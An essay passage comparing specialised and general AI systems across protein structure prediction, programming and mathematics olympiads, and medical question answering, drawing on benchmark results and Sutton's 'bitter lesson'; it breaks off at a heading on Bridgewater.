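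They replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, a method also used to generate images. During training, the program adds random errors to the positions of atoms in known structures and learns to undo them. To make a prediction, it starts with atoms in random positions and gradually corrects them. This part of the network does not guarantee that rotating the molecule makes no difference. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* says the new structure module drops almost everything people believed made AlphaFold 2 successful.

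But the rest of the network changed less. AlphaFold 3 still uses aligned sequences, though it processes them in only four blocks, and it keeps the 48 blocks that work on the pair table. Proteins with few known relatives remain harder for it to predict.

Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 did substantially better than strong specialised methods in every category but one. It beat programs that fit drugs into proteins, even though some of those programs used information from the solved structure that AlphaFold 3 did not have. The exception was RNA, where the best entry in a later CASP did better, with help from human experts. AlphaFold 3 also predicted single proteins more accurately than an earlier AlphaFold made for proteins and their complexes.

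The new design has drawbacks. Parts of some proteins have no fixed shape, and a diffusion model tends to give them one anyway. The designers reduced this problem by adding an earlier AlphaFold's predictions, which show these parts as loose ribbons, to the training data. AlphaFold 3 also sometimes produces the mirror image of the correct arrangement of atoms. It did so in 4.4% of cases in the drug test, even though it had received correct reference structures.

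### SimpleFold: standard parts

Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in removing designs made for proteins. It uses transformer blocks, the standard components of chatbots and many image generators, with no aligned sequences, pair table or triangle updates. The researchers randomly rotate the training structures to teach the network that orientation doesn't matter, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from rotated copies of each Go position.

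SimpleFold learns by a method called flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. If *x* is the true position of the atoms and *ε* a random one, training uses points on the straight line between them,

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon,$$

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The network sees $x_t$, *t* and the protein's sequence, and learns to predict the direction and distance $x-\epsilon$. For example, if one coordinate of an atom is 2 at the random position and 10 at the true one, it is 6 halfway along, and the correct answer is 8. To fold a new protein, SimpleFold starts from random positions and follows the network's predictions in 500 small steps.

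SimpleFold still relies on some knowledge of proteins. It gets its description of the sequence from ESM-2, groups atoms by amino acid, and has an extra training term for the distances between nearby atoms. AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold predicted most of the roughly 9 million structures used to train the largest version, so some of the knowledge in those specialised models may also have reached it through the data.

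### Scores on the same proteins

Wang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and SimpleFold on the same four sets of proteins. The table shows average GDT. CAMEO is another public test of folding programs. The designed proteins are ones scientists invented with computer programs.

| Test set | Proteins | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | SimpleFold (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO, 2022 | 183 | 84.4 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
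| CASP14 | 70 | 78.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| No known relatives | 77 | 74.7 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Designed | 62 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 87.7 |

AlphaFold 2's score of 78.3 is lower than the 92.4 it got in the CASP competition, partly because 78.3 is a mean over whole chains, while 92.4 is a median over the separate sections that CASP often scores. Apple also ran AlphaFold 2 without known structures of related proteins. AlphaFold 3 is not in the table because Abramson and colleagues evaluated it mainly on newer structures.

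The aligned sequences seem to be the most valuable of the specialised parts. ESMFold and SimpleFold, which don't use them, score 14 to 16 points below AlphaFold 2 on the difficult CASP14 proteins. AlphaFold 2's lead shrinks to 2 to 5 points on proteins with no known relatives, where there is nothing to align, and it has no lead on designed proteins. The triangle updates and geometric structure module seem to matter less. ESMFold has versions of both and SimpleFold has neither, but SimpleFold scores only 2.4 points below ESMFold on CAMEO and slightly above it on the other three sets.

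This comparison does not isolate the effect of each part, because the programs also differ in size and training data. SimpleFold has about 30 times as many adjustable connection strengths, or parameters, as AlphaFold 2. It may have needed that extra size, and the millions of predicted structures, to make up for its simpler design.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the borrowed predictions helped, using a medium-sized SimpleFold of about 700 million parameters. Trained only on the roughly 160,000 experimental structures, it scored 50.1 on CASP14. They then used this version to predict more structures, trained a new copy on them, and repeated the process once. The score rose to 56.5, compared with 59.1 for the version trained on AlphaFold's and ESMFold's predictions. The corresponding scores on CAMEO were 72.6, 74.9 and 78.8. So SimpleFold can learn a good deal without the specialised models'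 predictions, but it does better with them. AlphaFold 2 also trained on about 350,000 of its own predictions.

SimpleFold's simpler blocks do not always save computing time. One pass through its largest network takes about 1.4 trillion operations for a protein of 256 amino acids, compared with 31 trillion for AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold makes 500 passes. On the same graphics processor, SimpleFold took 37 seconds for a protein of this length and AlphaFold 2 took 8. At 1,024 amino acids, both took about 111 seconds. These times probably leave out AlphaFold 2's database search, and including it would favour SimpleFold.

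### The bitter lesson

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton discusses chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their programs. Sutton argues that this helped at first, but that progress then slowed and methods that could use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers would have liked their own knowledge to matter more.

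Protein folding fits this pattern in part. AlphaFold 3 dropped the geometric structure module and became more accurate. SimpleFold's score on CASP14 rises from 51.3 for its smallest version to 63.9 for its largest, which is still well below AlphaFold 2, a much smaller network from five years earlier. Only 0.9 points of that gain came from the last increase in size, from 1.6 billion to 2.9 billion parameters, even though the larger model also had more than four times as many training structures. Sutton's claim is about the long run, so this doesn't refute it, but knowledge of proteins was still valuable in 2025.

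The alignment is the most valuable part, and it least resembles the knowledge Sutton had in mind because it is mostly data. The program looks up how a protein's relatives evolved, and a general system with access to the same databases could do the same. This is close to Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland's remedy of giving a general learner access to everything its designers can look up.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who accept Sutton's lesson, expect that knowledge about proteins will matter less in future but that working only on proteins will remain valuable. SimpleFold supports the first claim, at least on the easier proteins, but it can't support the second because it only folds proteins. Testing the second would require training the same network on other tasks as well and seeing whether its folding became worse.

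AlphaFold 3 comes closer to such a test, since it handles many more kinds of molecule than its predecessor and also improved on proteins. This counts against the idea that broadening a system's task must make it worse at the original one. But its design and training also changed, so the broader task may have helped, made no difference or slightly reduced its accuracy on proteins. All its tasks also involve the same physics and chemistry, so they are much more alike than the tasks a general AI would have to handle.

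Training one model for several tasks seems to have had a drawback. AlphaFold 3 reached its best performance at some tasks early and then got worse at them, probably because it began to memorise the few examples it had, while it was still improving at others. A program with one task can stop training when it performs best at that task. For AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues changed how often each kind of example appeared in training, and chose when to stop by a weighted average of the model's scores.

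### General language models

The papers on AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold compare folding programs with one another, not with a general language model. The general science model Intern-S1-Pro beat a specialised biology model at predicting properties such as a protein's fluorescence, but a model can predict how brightly a protein glows without being able to predict the positions of its atoms.

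A chatbot without tools would have to write out the structure as text. For a protein of 300 amino acids, with about nine atoms each, it would have to write about 8,100 coordinates, and many small errors could add up to a badly wrong shape. SimpleFold shows that the type of network used in chatbots can fold proteins, but it was trained on protein structures and outputs atom positions directly. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model trained mainly on text would do.

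A language model with tools can match AlphaFold 2 by running it, just as it can match Stockfish in chess by running Stockfish. It could do slightly better than any single folding program by choosing between several. On an even mix of CASP14 and designed proteins, AlphaFold 2 would average 81.7. Using SimpleFold for the designed proteins would raise this to 83.0.

A selector can also use the programs' own estimates of their accuracy. AlphaFold 2 already does this on a small scale by running five trained copies of its network and keeping the prediction with the highest estimated accuracy. The estimates are imperfect, correlating at 0.76 with the true accuracy, so choosing by them is less safe than choosing among logic solvers, whose solutions anyone can check.

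### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues state their prediction about proteins and laundry in two ways. They say in one place that the combined system will not match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts, and elsewhere only that it is unlikely to outperform a specialist. A tie would refute the stronger prediction but not the weaker one.

AlphaFold 2's success is reasonable support for building specialists, since its design was far ahead of everything else in 2020. But the programs it beat at CASP14 were also built for proteins, and no general-purpose system with the same training data and computing power entered. Its win shows that it was a better specialist than they were, not that working only on proteins made it better.

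The argument from finite resources is stronger, and comparing SimpleFold models of different sizes gives a rough estimate of how strong. If the largest model divided its parameters equally among several tasks that neither helped nor interfered with one another, it should fold proteins about as well as a SimpleFold model with only one task's share of the parameters.

| Tasks sharing the network | Nearest SimpleFold (parameters) | CASP14 | CAMEO |
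|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 billion | 63.9 | 80.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 billion | 63.0 | 79.9 |
| 8 | 360 million | 58.5 | 78.2 |
| 30 | 94 million | 51.3 | 74.6 |

By this estimate, adding laundry would lower the CASP14 score by about one point, while doing without AlphaFold 2's specialised design and data lowers it by about 14. Sharing the network among thirty tasks would lower the score by 12.6 points, nearly as much. The smaller versions also trained on fewer structures, so the figures probably overstate the effect of size alone. But laundry might need more than half the network, and training on it might interfere with what the network learned about proteins.

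An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train one plain transformer on proteins only and another of the same size on both proteins and recordings of a robot folding clothes. In one version, both networks would get the same amount of protein training, and the second would get the robot training in addition. If the second still predicted protein structures less accurately, sharing the network would be the cause. In the other version, both would get the same total computing power, so the second would have less for proteins. If the second did worse only in this version, that would mean breadth reduces accuracy only by leaving less computing power for proteins. Both versions would need several repeats and more than 70 test proteins, because a difference of one point could easily be due to chance.

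The researchers could test the exception for specialised parts by adding a third network with separate sections for proteins and clothes. If only the third network matched the protein specialist, Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction would be correct.

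## Programming and mathematics contests: specialised pipelines and general reasoning models

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, February 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares a model that the company had prepared for one programming contest with o3, a later and more general model that had no such preparation. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The comparison has much looser controls than the protein experiment would need.

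The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours, over two days, to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks, such as a version with inputs small enough for a slow program to handle. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask.

### A pipeline for one olympiad

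OpenAI started with its general reasoning model o1 and gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The resulting model, o1-ioi, entered the 2024 olympiad with a pipeline designed for the contest:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
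2. It also wrote programs that generate test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The pipeline kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. The pipeline ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped the candidates whose outputs were all the same.
4. It ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for errors, for failing the sample tests in the problem, and for earlier submissions from the same group. The developers had tuned these penalties on problems from previous olympiads.
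5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

Two programs that agree on 256 inputs will probably both be right or both be wrong, so the grouping avoids wasted submissions, which matters when correct programs are very rare. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct, 10,000 candidates contain about ten correct ones, but 50 random picks have only a 5% chance of including any.

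o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random picks per problem would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The pipeline had therefore gained 57 of the roughly 206 points that random picking would have missed.

On Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and gives competitors ratings similar to Elo, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra training on code raised it to 1,807, rejecting programs that failed the sample tests raised it to 2,092, and the full pipeline raised it to 2,214. More than half of the gain came from the sample tests, which most human programmers would also run.

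### How o3 tests its own programs

o3 scored 395.64 on the same olympiad problems with 50 submissions each, and 2,724 on Codeforces. It received each olympiad problem whole, without the division into subtasks, and produced 1,024 candidates per problem. El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that the specialised pipeline was no longer necessary.

o3 did part of the pipeline's work while writing a single answer. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two on small inputs. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list of a million. A simple program can add up every possible stretch of the list, which takes far too long for a million numbers but is easy for eight. A fast program goes through the list only once, but is easier to get wrong. If the two agree on thousands of random lists of eight numbers, the fast one is probably right,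 although it might still fail on much larger inputs.

o3 learned to check its solutions against a slower program without anyone having to build that method in. It could run code while working on an answer, and reinforcement learning favours any habit that makes the final program more likely to be correct. The slower program also gives a probably correct answer for each generated input, whereas the specialised pipeline could only show which candidate programs agreed with one another.

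### What the comparison leaves open

This looks like another example of the bitter lesson, since more training replaced a strategy that people had designed. But o3 had trained with much more computing power than o1, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. o3 was also not new to programming contests, because its developers had used Codeforces problems to monitor its progress during training. Although they had not prepared it for one particular contest, it had probably practised the same kind of problem.

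o3 also had some outside help with selection. At the olympiad, its developers submitted the 50 candidates that had used the most computation, which is a simple rule but still one that people chose. On Codeforces, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 candidates per problem, and o3 could submit ten. On one problem only six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct program about 5% of the time, but the program ranked first was correct.

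Testing whether specialised pipelines had become useless would require running o3 with o1-ioi's pipeline. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA did something similar in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a general reasoning model that anyone can download, to write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad, then compared ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem.

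| Method of choosing | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Groups ranked by majority vote | 314.22 |
| Groups ranked by a tournament | 446.75 |

In the tournament, the model compared programs from two groups at a time and picked one as the better. This method scored 147 points more than random selection and passed the gold threshold of 438.3. Selecting the programs with the longest reasoning, a rule similar to the one used for o3, scored lower than random selection.

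So a pipeline can still add a great deal to a good general model, though the tournament takes extra computing. But only the pipeline was specialised for the olympiad. The same general model wrote the programs and test inputs and made the judgements, whereas SATzilla's selector relied on separate specialised solvers.

### General models in the contests of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI itself used a much simpler method at the 2025 informatics olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), the company entered a group of general reasoning models and used another model and a basic rule to choose among their answers. The system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. Its best model had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and OpenAI entered it unmodified.

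A few weeks later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the contest (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5, then OpenAI's main public model, solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The models could run code but had no internet access.

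Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, including one that no human team solved. Lin and Cheng (2025) say in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that its reinforcement learning included some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. For each contest problem, several copies of the model proposed programs, tested them and revised them using the results of all the attempts. These systems are general, but they have been trained extensively on programming.

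In July 2026, an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for some of the world's best programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let the model use more computing on each problem. A year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in that division.

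These results are strong evidence that a general model can reach the top level without a pipeline for each contest. They don't show how well a specialised system with the same resources would have done. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used at the 2025 informatics olympiad.

### NVIDIA's specialist at the 2026 olympiad

In August 2026 a specialised system outscored every human contestant at the informatics olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, which People's Daily also reports in *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA ran the system on up to 760 graphics processors, without the olympiad's supervision but within the human contestants'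 limits on time, submissions and internet access.

Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large general model, on GLM-5.2's solutions to contest problems. GLM-5.2 is also a general model. Their pipeline generated 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and gave the model their scores before the next round. For the fifth and last round, they raised the number of programs to 1,000 and added a new way to choose among them. Five later runs of the standard pipeline, without these changes, scored 521.72 on average and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The changes made for this contest may therefore have added little, and at least one of those later runs would have lost to Xu.

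The single-answer scores on the 2025 problems are a better measure of the fine-tuning's effect. *CC* marks the versions that Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned for programming contests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model the same size as Nano-CC, trained on several fields, including mathematics and programming.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Score for one answer (% of points) |
|---|---|---|
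| Nemotron-3-Nano | 3 billion | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 3 billion | 37.2 |
| Nano-CC | 3 billion | 48.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 55 billion | 45.5 |
| Ultra-CC, trained on GLM-5.2's solutions | 55 billion | 59.4 |

The specialist, Nano-CC, did best of the three small models and slightly better than the unspecialised Ultra, which uses 18 times as many parameters for each token, although Ultra stayed slightly ahead on two other sets of contest problems. This is good evidence that specialisation can make a small model perform much better for the amount of computation it uses. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from being narrow and how much from more practice, because Nano-CC trained three times on 1.2 million solutions to contest problems. Ficek and colleagues tested their models on programming contests, so their results also don't show whether the fine-tuning weakened other abilities.

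However, GLM-5.2, the general model that had supplied the training solutions, gave the best single answers, scoring 66.0% against 59.4% for the specialist that learned from it. The pipeline also added far more than fine-tuning did. It raised the score of an earlier Ultra-CC, trained on another general model's solutions, from 304 points with one answer per problem to 502, while fine-tuning had added only about 31. Running GLM-5.2 in the same pipeline, with the same processors and time limit, would show whether the winning system needed a specialised model.

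For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues also stored Ultra-CC's parameters at lower precision. This cut its single-answer score from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. They judged that making many more attempts would help more than improving each one, which makes sense when the scoring system immediately reports which attempts succeed.

### AlphaProof and Deep Think

Mathematics went through a similar change between 2024 and 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, which contestants attempt over two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which it presented in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

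AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. The model proposes steps, a search explores them, and the system learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. For a hard contest problem, it also generates many variations and trains on those before trying the original again. AlphaGeometry 2 works only on geometry and combines a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules.

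According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

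At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's experimental model also solved five, without tools. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher's claim that the model succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing per answer.

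The two years had different problems, so the seven-point difference is weak evidence of how much better the newer systems were. It is more impressive that the general models needed neither translators nor extra days. But Deep Think did have specialised preparation, much the same as the help a student gets when preparing for the IMO. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, it had trained on many solutions to mathematics problems and received hints on how to approach olympiad questions.

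Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote each claimed a perfect score for their model at the 2026 IMO, where seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. RedNote also said that the organisers had marked its model's solutions and that nobody had helped the model during the test. A perfect score doesn't show how specialised a system is, and no specialist could score higher.

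### Proofs that a computer can check

Specialised formal provers also improved. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four of the six 2025 IMO problems in Lean within three days, and a fifth after the contest. Harmonic's Aristotle also produced Lean proofs for five. In December 2025, a newer version of Seed-Prover solved 11 of the 12 problems in that year's Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, within nine hours. The formal provers had matched or nearly matched the general models in number of problems solved, though Seed-Prover took much longer on the IMO problems.

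By 2026 the two kinds of system also worked together. In January, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle together solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a final proof in Lean. Aristotle itself combines planning in ordinary language, proof search in Lean and a separate solver for geometry.

People can rely on a formal proof without trusting the system that wrote it. Suppose a general model writes a proof of 1,000 steps and each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being correct, and a mathematician might need weeks to find a mistake. Lean can check a formal version of the proof automatically. Automatic checking matters more for a long research proof, or for a proof that aircraft software will never fail in a certain way, than for an olympiad answer that an expert can mark in an hour.

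Automatic proof checking also helps in training, because a formal prover can learn from millions of attempts without a person marking them. Programming contests have a weaker version of this advantage, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, whereas a formal proof covers all the inputs included in its statement.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Its subtraction on natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, for example, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy or false one. People still have to read the formal statement, even if they don't read the proof.

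A general model can also learn to write proofs in Lean, and once Lean accepts them they are as reliable as those of a specialised prover. That reliability comes from the checker, a narrow program that any system can use. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so the model still has to find it, whereas Stockfish supplies the chess moves itself.

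## Medicine and finance: specialised language models against general ones

Comparisons of language models in medicine and finance rely on exam questions or experts' opinions, because no program can check a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof, and there is no authoritative list of the news articles a fund manager should read. Which model did better has depended a good deal on who wrote the questions.

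### Four ways to specialise a language model

The most expensive way to specialise a language model is to train it from scratch on one field's text, because it also has to learn language itself. Fine-tuning avoids this by further training a general model that has already learned language. Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A search program finds relevant passages in a library, such as a collection of medical guidelines, and the model receives them along with the question. The cheapest way is to put fixed instructions in front of every question, which may give the model a role, such as a cautious cardiologist.

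When a hospital changes its recommended dose of an antibiotic, someone can update a retrieval system by replacing one document, or a model with fixed instructions by editing one line. A fine-tuned model may keep giving the old dose until somebody trains it again. But fine-tuning can use thousands of examples to teach a model a judgement that nobody knows how to write down as an instruction.

All these methods except training from scratch start with a general model. A "medical model" is therefore usually a general model with additions, and it can perform worse than a newer general model simply because it started from an older one.

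All four methods had well-known trials in 2023 or soon after. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a mixture that was about half financial text, but GPT-4 soon did better on several financial tests. Google's fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 with no extra training, using a method called Medprompt that retrieved similar solved questions as examples and took a vote among several answers. MedQA has since become too easy to separate the best models. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a specialised model called Darwin answered every question correctly. The general model Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, missing two of the 660 questions, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence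 launches 4 medical AI models*.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

In June 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and his colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing two specialised products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on two tests of 500 items each. One of these, OpenAI's HealthBench, measures how closely answers to health questions match the views of expert clinicians.

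| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions, which could easily be luck. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger.

The third test used 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve doctors judged the answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors judged each answer. All three general models did clearly better than the two clinical products, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

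Oermann and colleagues concluded that the clinical products are probably safe for routine use but no better than the leading general models. They could not say why, because neither company discloses which language model its product uses or how it trained that model. The products may run on older general models, or their search programs may retrieve unhelpful passages. The study is good evidence about which product to choose. Because nobody tested the same underlying model with and without medical specialisation, it is only weak evidence about whether specialisation helps.

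Both companies objected. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence called for the paper to be retracted, citing "irredeemable methodological flaws" and a conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a rival product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed the relevant interests and stood by their results.

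The more important objection is that general models may have learned the published test questions and their answers. The journal's reviewers raised this too, so the researchers added the 100 private questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, found that part of the study the most convincing, though she thinks doctors' overall rankings favour general models because they write more fluently. Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, argued that the language models that mark HealthBench tend to give higher marks to answers resembling their own. That might explain some of the gap on HealthBench, but not the doctors' ratings.

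OpenEvidence's position on tests has been inconsistent. In July its founder, Daniel Nadler, told STAT News that researchers who wanted access to its software could not use multiple-choice benchmarks. Six weeks later the company announced Darwin's perfect score on MedQA.

### Two studies that favoured the clinical products

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another research group, led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes the group's study, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Doctors rated answers to more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's users, and preferred OpenEvidence to three general models on five measures, including accuracy. The company supplied the questions and paid the doctors.

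The general models and OpenEvidence each did better on questions that doctors had written for that kind of system. The NYU questions, written for a general model, were short, and those written for OpenEvidence were much longer. People learn to ask a tool the sort of question it answers well, so each set may have favoured the kind of system it was written for.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on 100 real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture, by how much good or harm each would do. A system lost marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one.

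In the July 2026 version, four clinical products that use retrieval, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. Palmer reports 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a system may be less likely to make if it can consult the relevant guideline.

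I would expect instructions to matter here too, and they did.

A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical products worse, but the clinical products still performed better as a group. Better instructions can therefore give a general model part of the clinical products' advantage.

This is the best of the three studies for comparing safety, because the specialists rated the actions in advance and fluent answers earned no extra credit. It still doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because the products' underlying models are secret. The study did not test UpToDate Expert AI.

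Wu and colleagues also ran a trial with 101 doctors. Those who could consult GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but worse than many AI systems working alone, because when selecting from the model's advice they often left out good suggestions. Adam Rodman, a physician who co-wrote the study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

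### Microsoft's panel of roles

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, specialises a general model entirely through instructions. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes it as a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. The panel starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests, discusses the possibilities and commits to a diagnosis.

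Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. *Science* published the results in October 2026. The doctors worked alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle the complex cases. The tests used written records instead of live patients, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that a program could make up an answer when the record did not contain one.

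Comparing a model with and without the panel shows what the roles add. The table combines complex-case figures from UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and Inc. Russia.

| Model | Alone (% correct) | With the panel (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | about 69 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | about 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | about 87 |

The panel also cut GPT-5's estimated cost per case from about $8,400 to about $5,400. On the emergency cases, it made no clear difference to accuracy or cost.

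Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most from the panel, but still did worse with it than GPT-5 did without it. The choice of general model thus mattered more than the medical roles. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the system, reports that the panel reached 80% with OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 later came close to that with only a short prompt, much as o3 had not needed the hand-written pipeline for programming contests. However, GPT-5.5 gained about 15 points from the panel, so newer models can still benefit from such instructions.

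### Specialists that lose in their own field

Fine-tuning a model on a field does not guarantee that it will improve in that field. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, with a physics specialist and a chemistry specialist built from the same base. The ordinary version did at least as well in every science they tested, and its advantage was clearest in physics and chemistry. Each specialist answered some questions the ordinary version got wrong, but these were spread fairly evenly across the sciences. The results were similar when they compared specialists with a general model of a different design.

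The comparison covered only a few small specialists, and the ordinary Llama had also received further training after the base model they shared. The physics specialist, cosmosage, was made for cosmology rather than physics as a whole. The results show that a model's label is a poor guide to its ability, but they do not show that fine-tuning usually fails.

Marjanović and colleagues then combined models into pools drawn from 23 models. A selector that always chose the best answer would improve with every useful model added to the pool. They tested three real selectors: a router that chose a model before it answered, a majority vote, and a language model that judged the answers. With all three, larger pools nearly always did worse, and most pools did worse than their own best member. Asking the strongest model the same question five times and taking the majority answer raised its score on Humanity's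 Last Exam, a very difficult test, from 29.4% to 32.2%. Adding different models usually lowered the result, since weaker models can outvote a better one.

This is a problem for *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, which proposes replacing one very large model with many small specialists and a small general model that sends each question to the right ones. The paper acknowledges that a small model trained on good text from its field may recall facts well without reasoning deeply, so it recommends training on examples generated from explicit structures, such as a network of facts about drugs and their interactions. But even with better specialists, the general model would still have to recognise which of them to trust.

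### Bridgewater's private judgements

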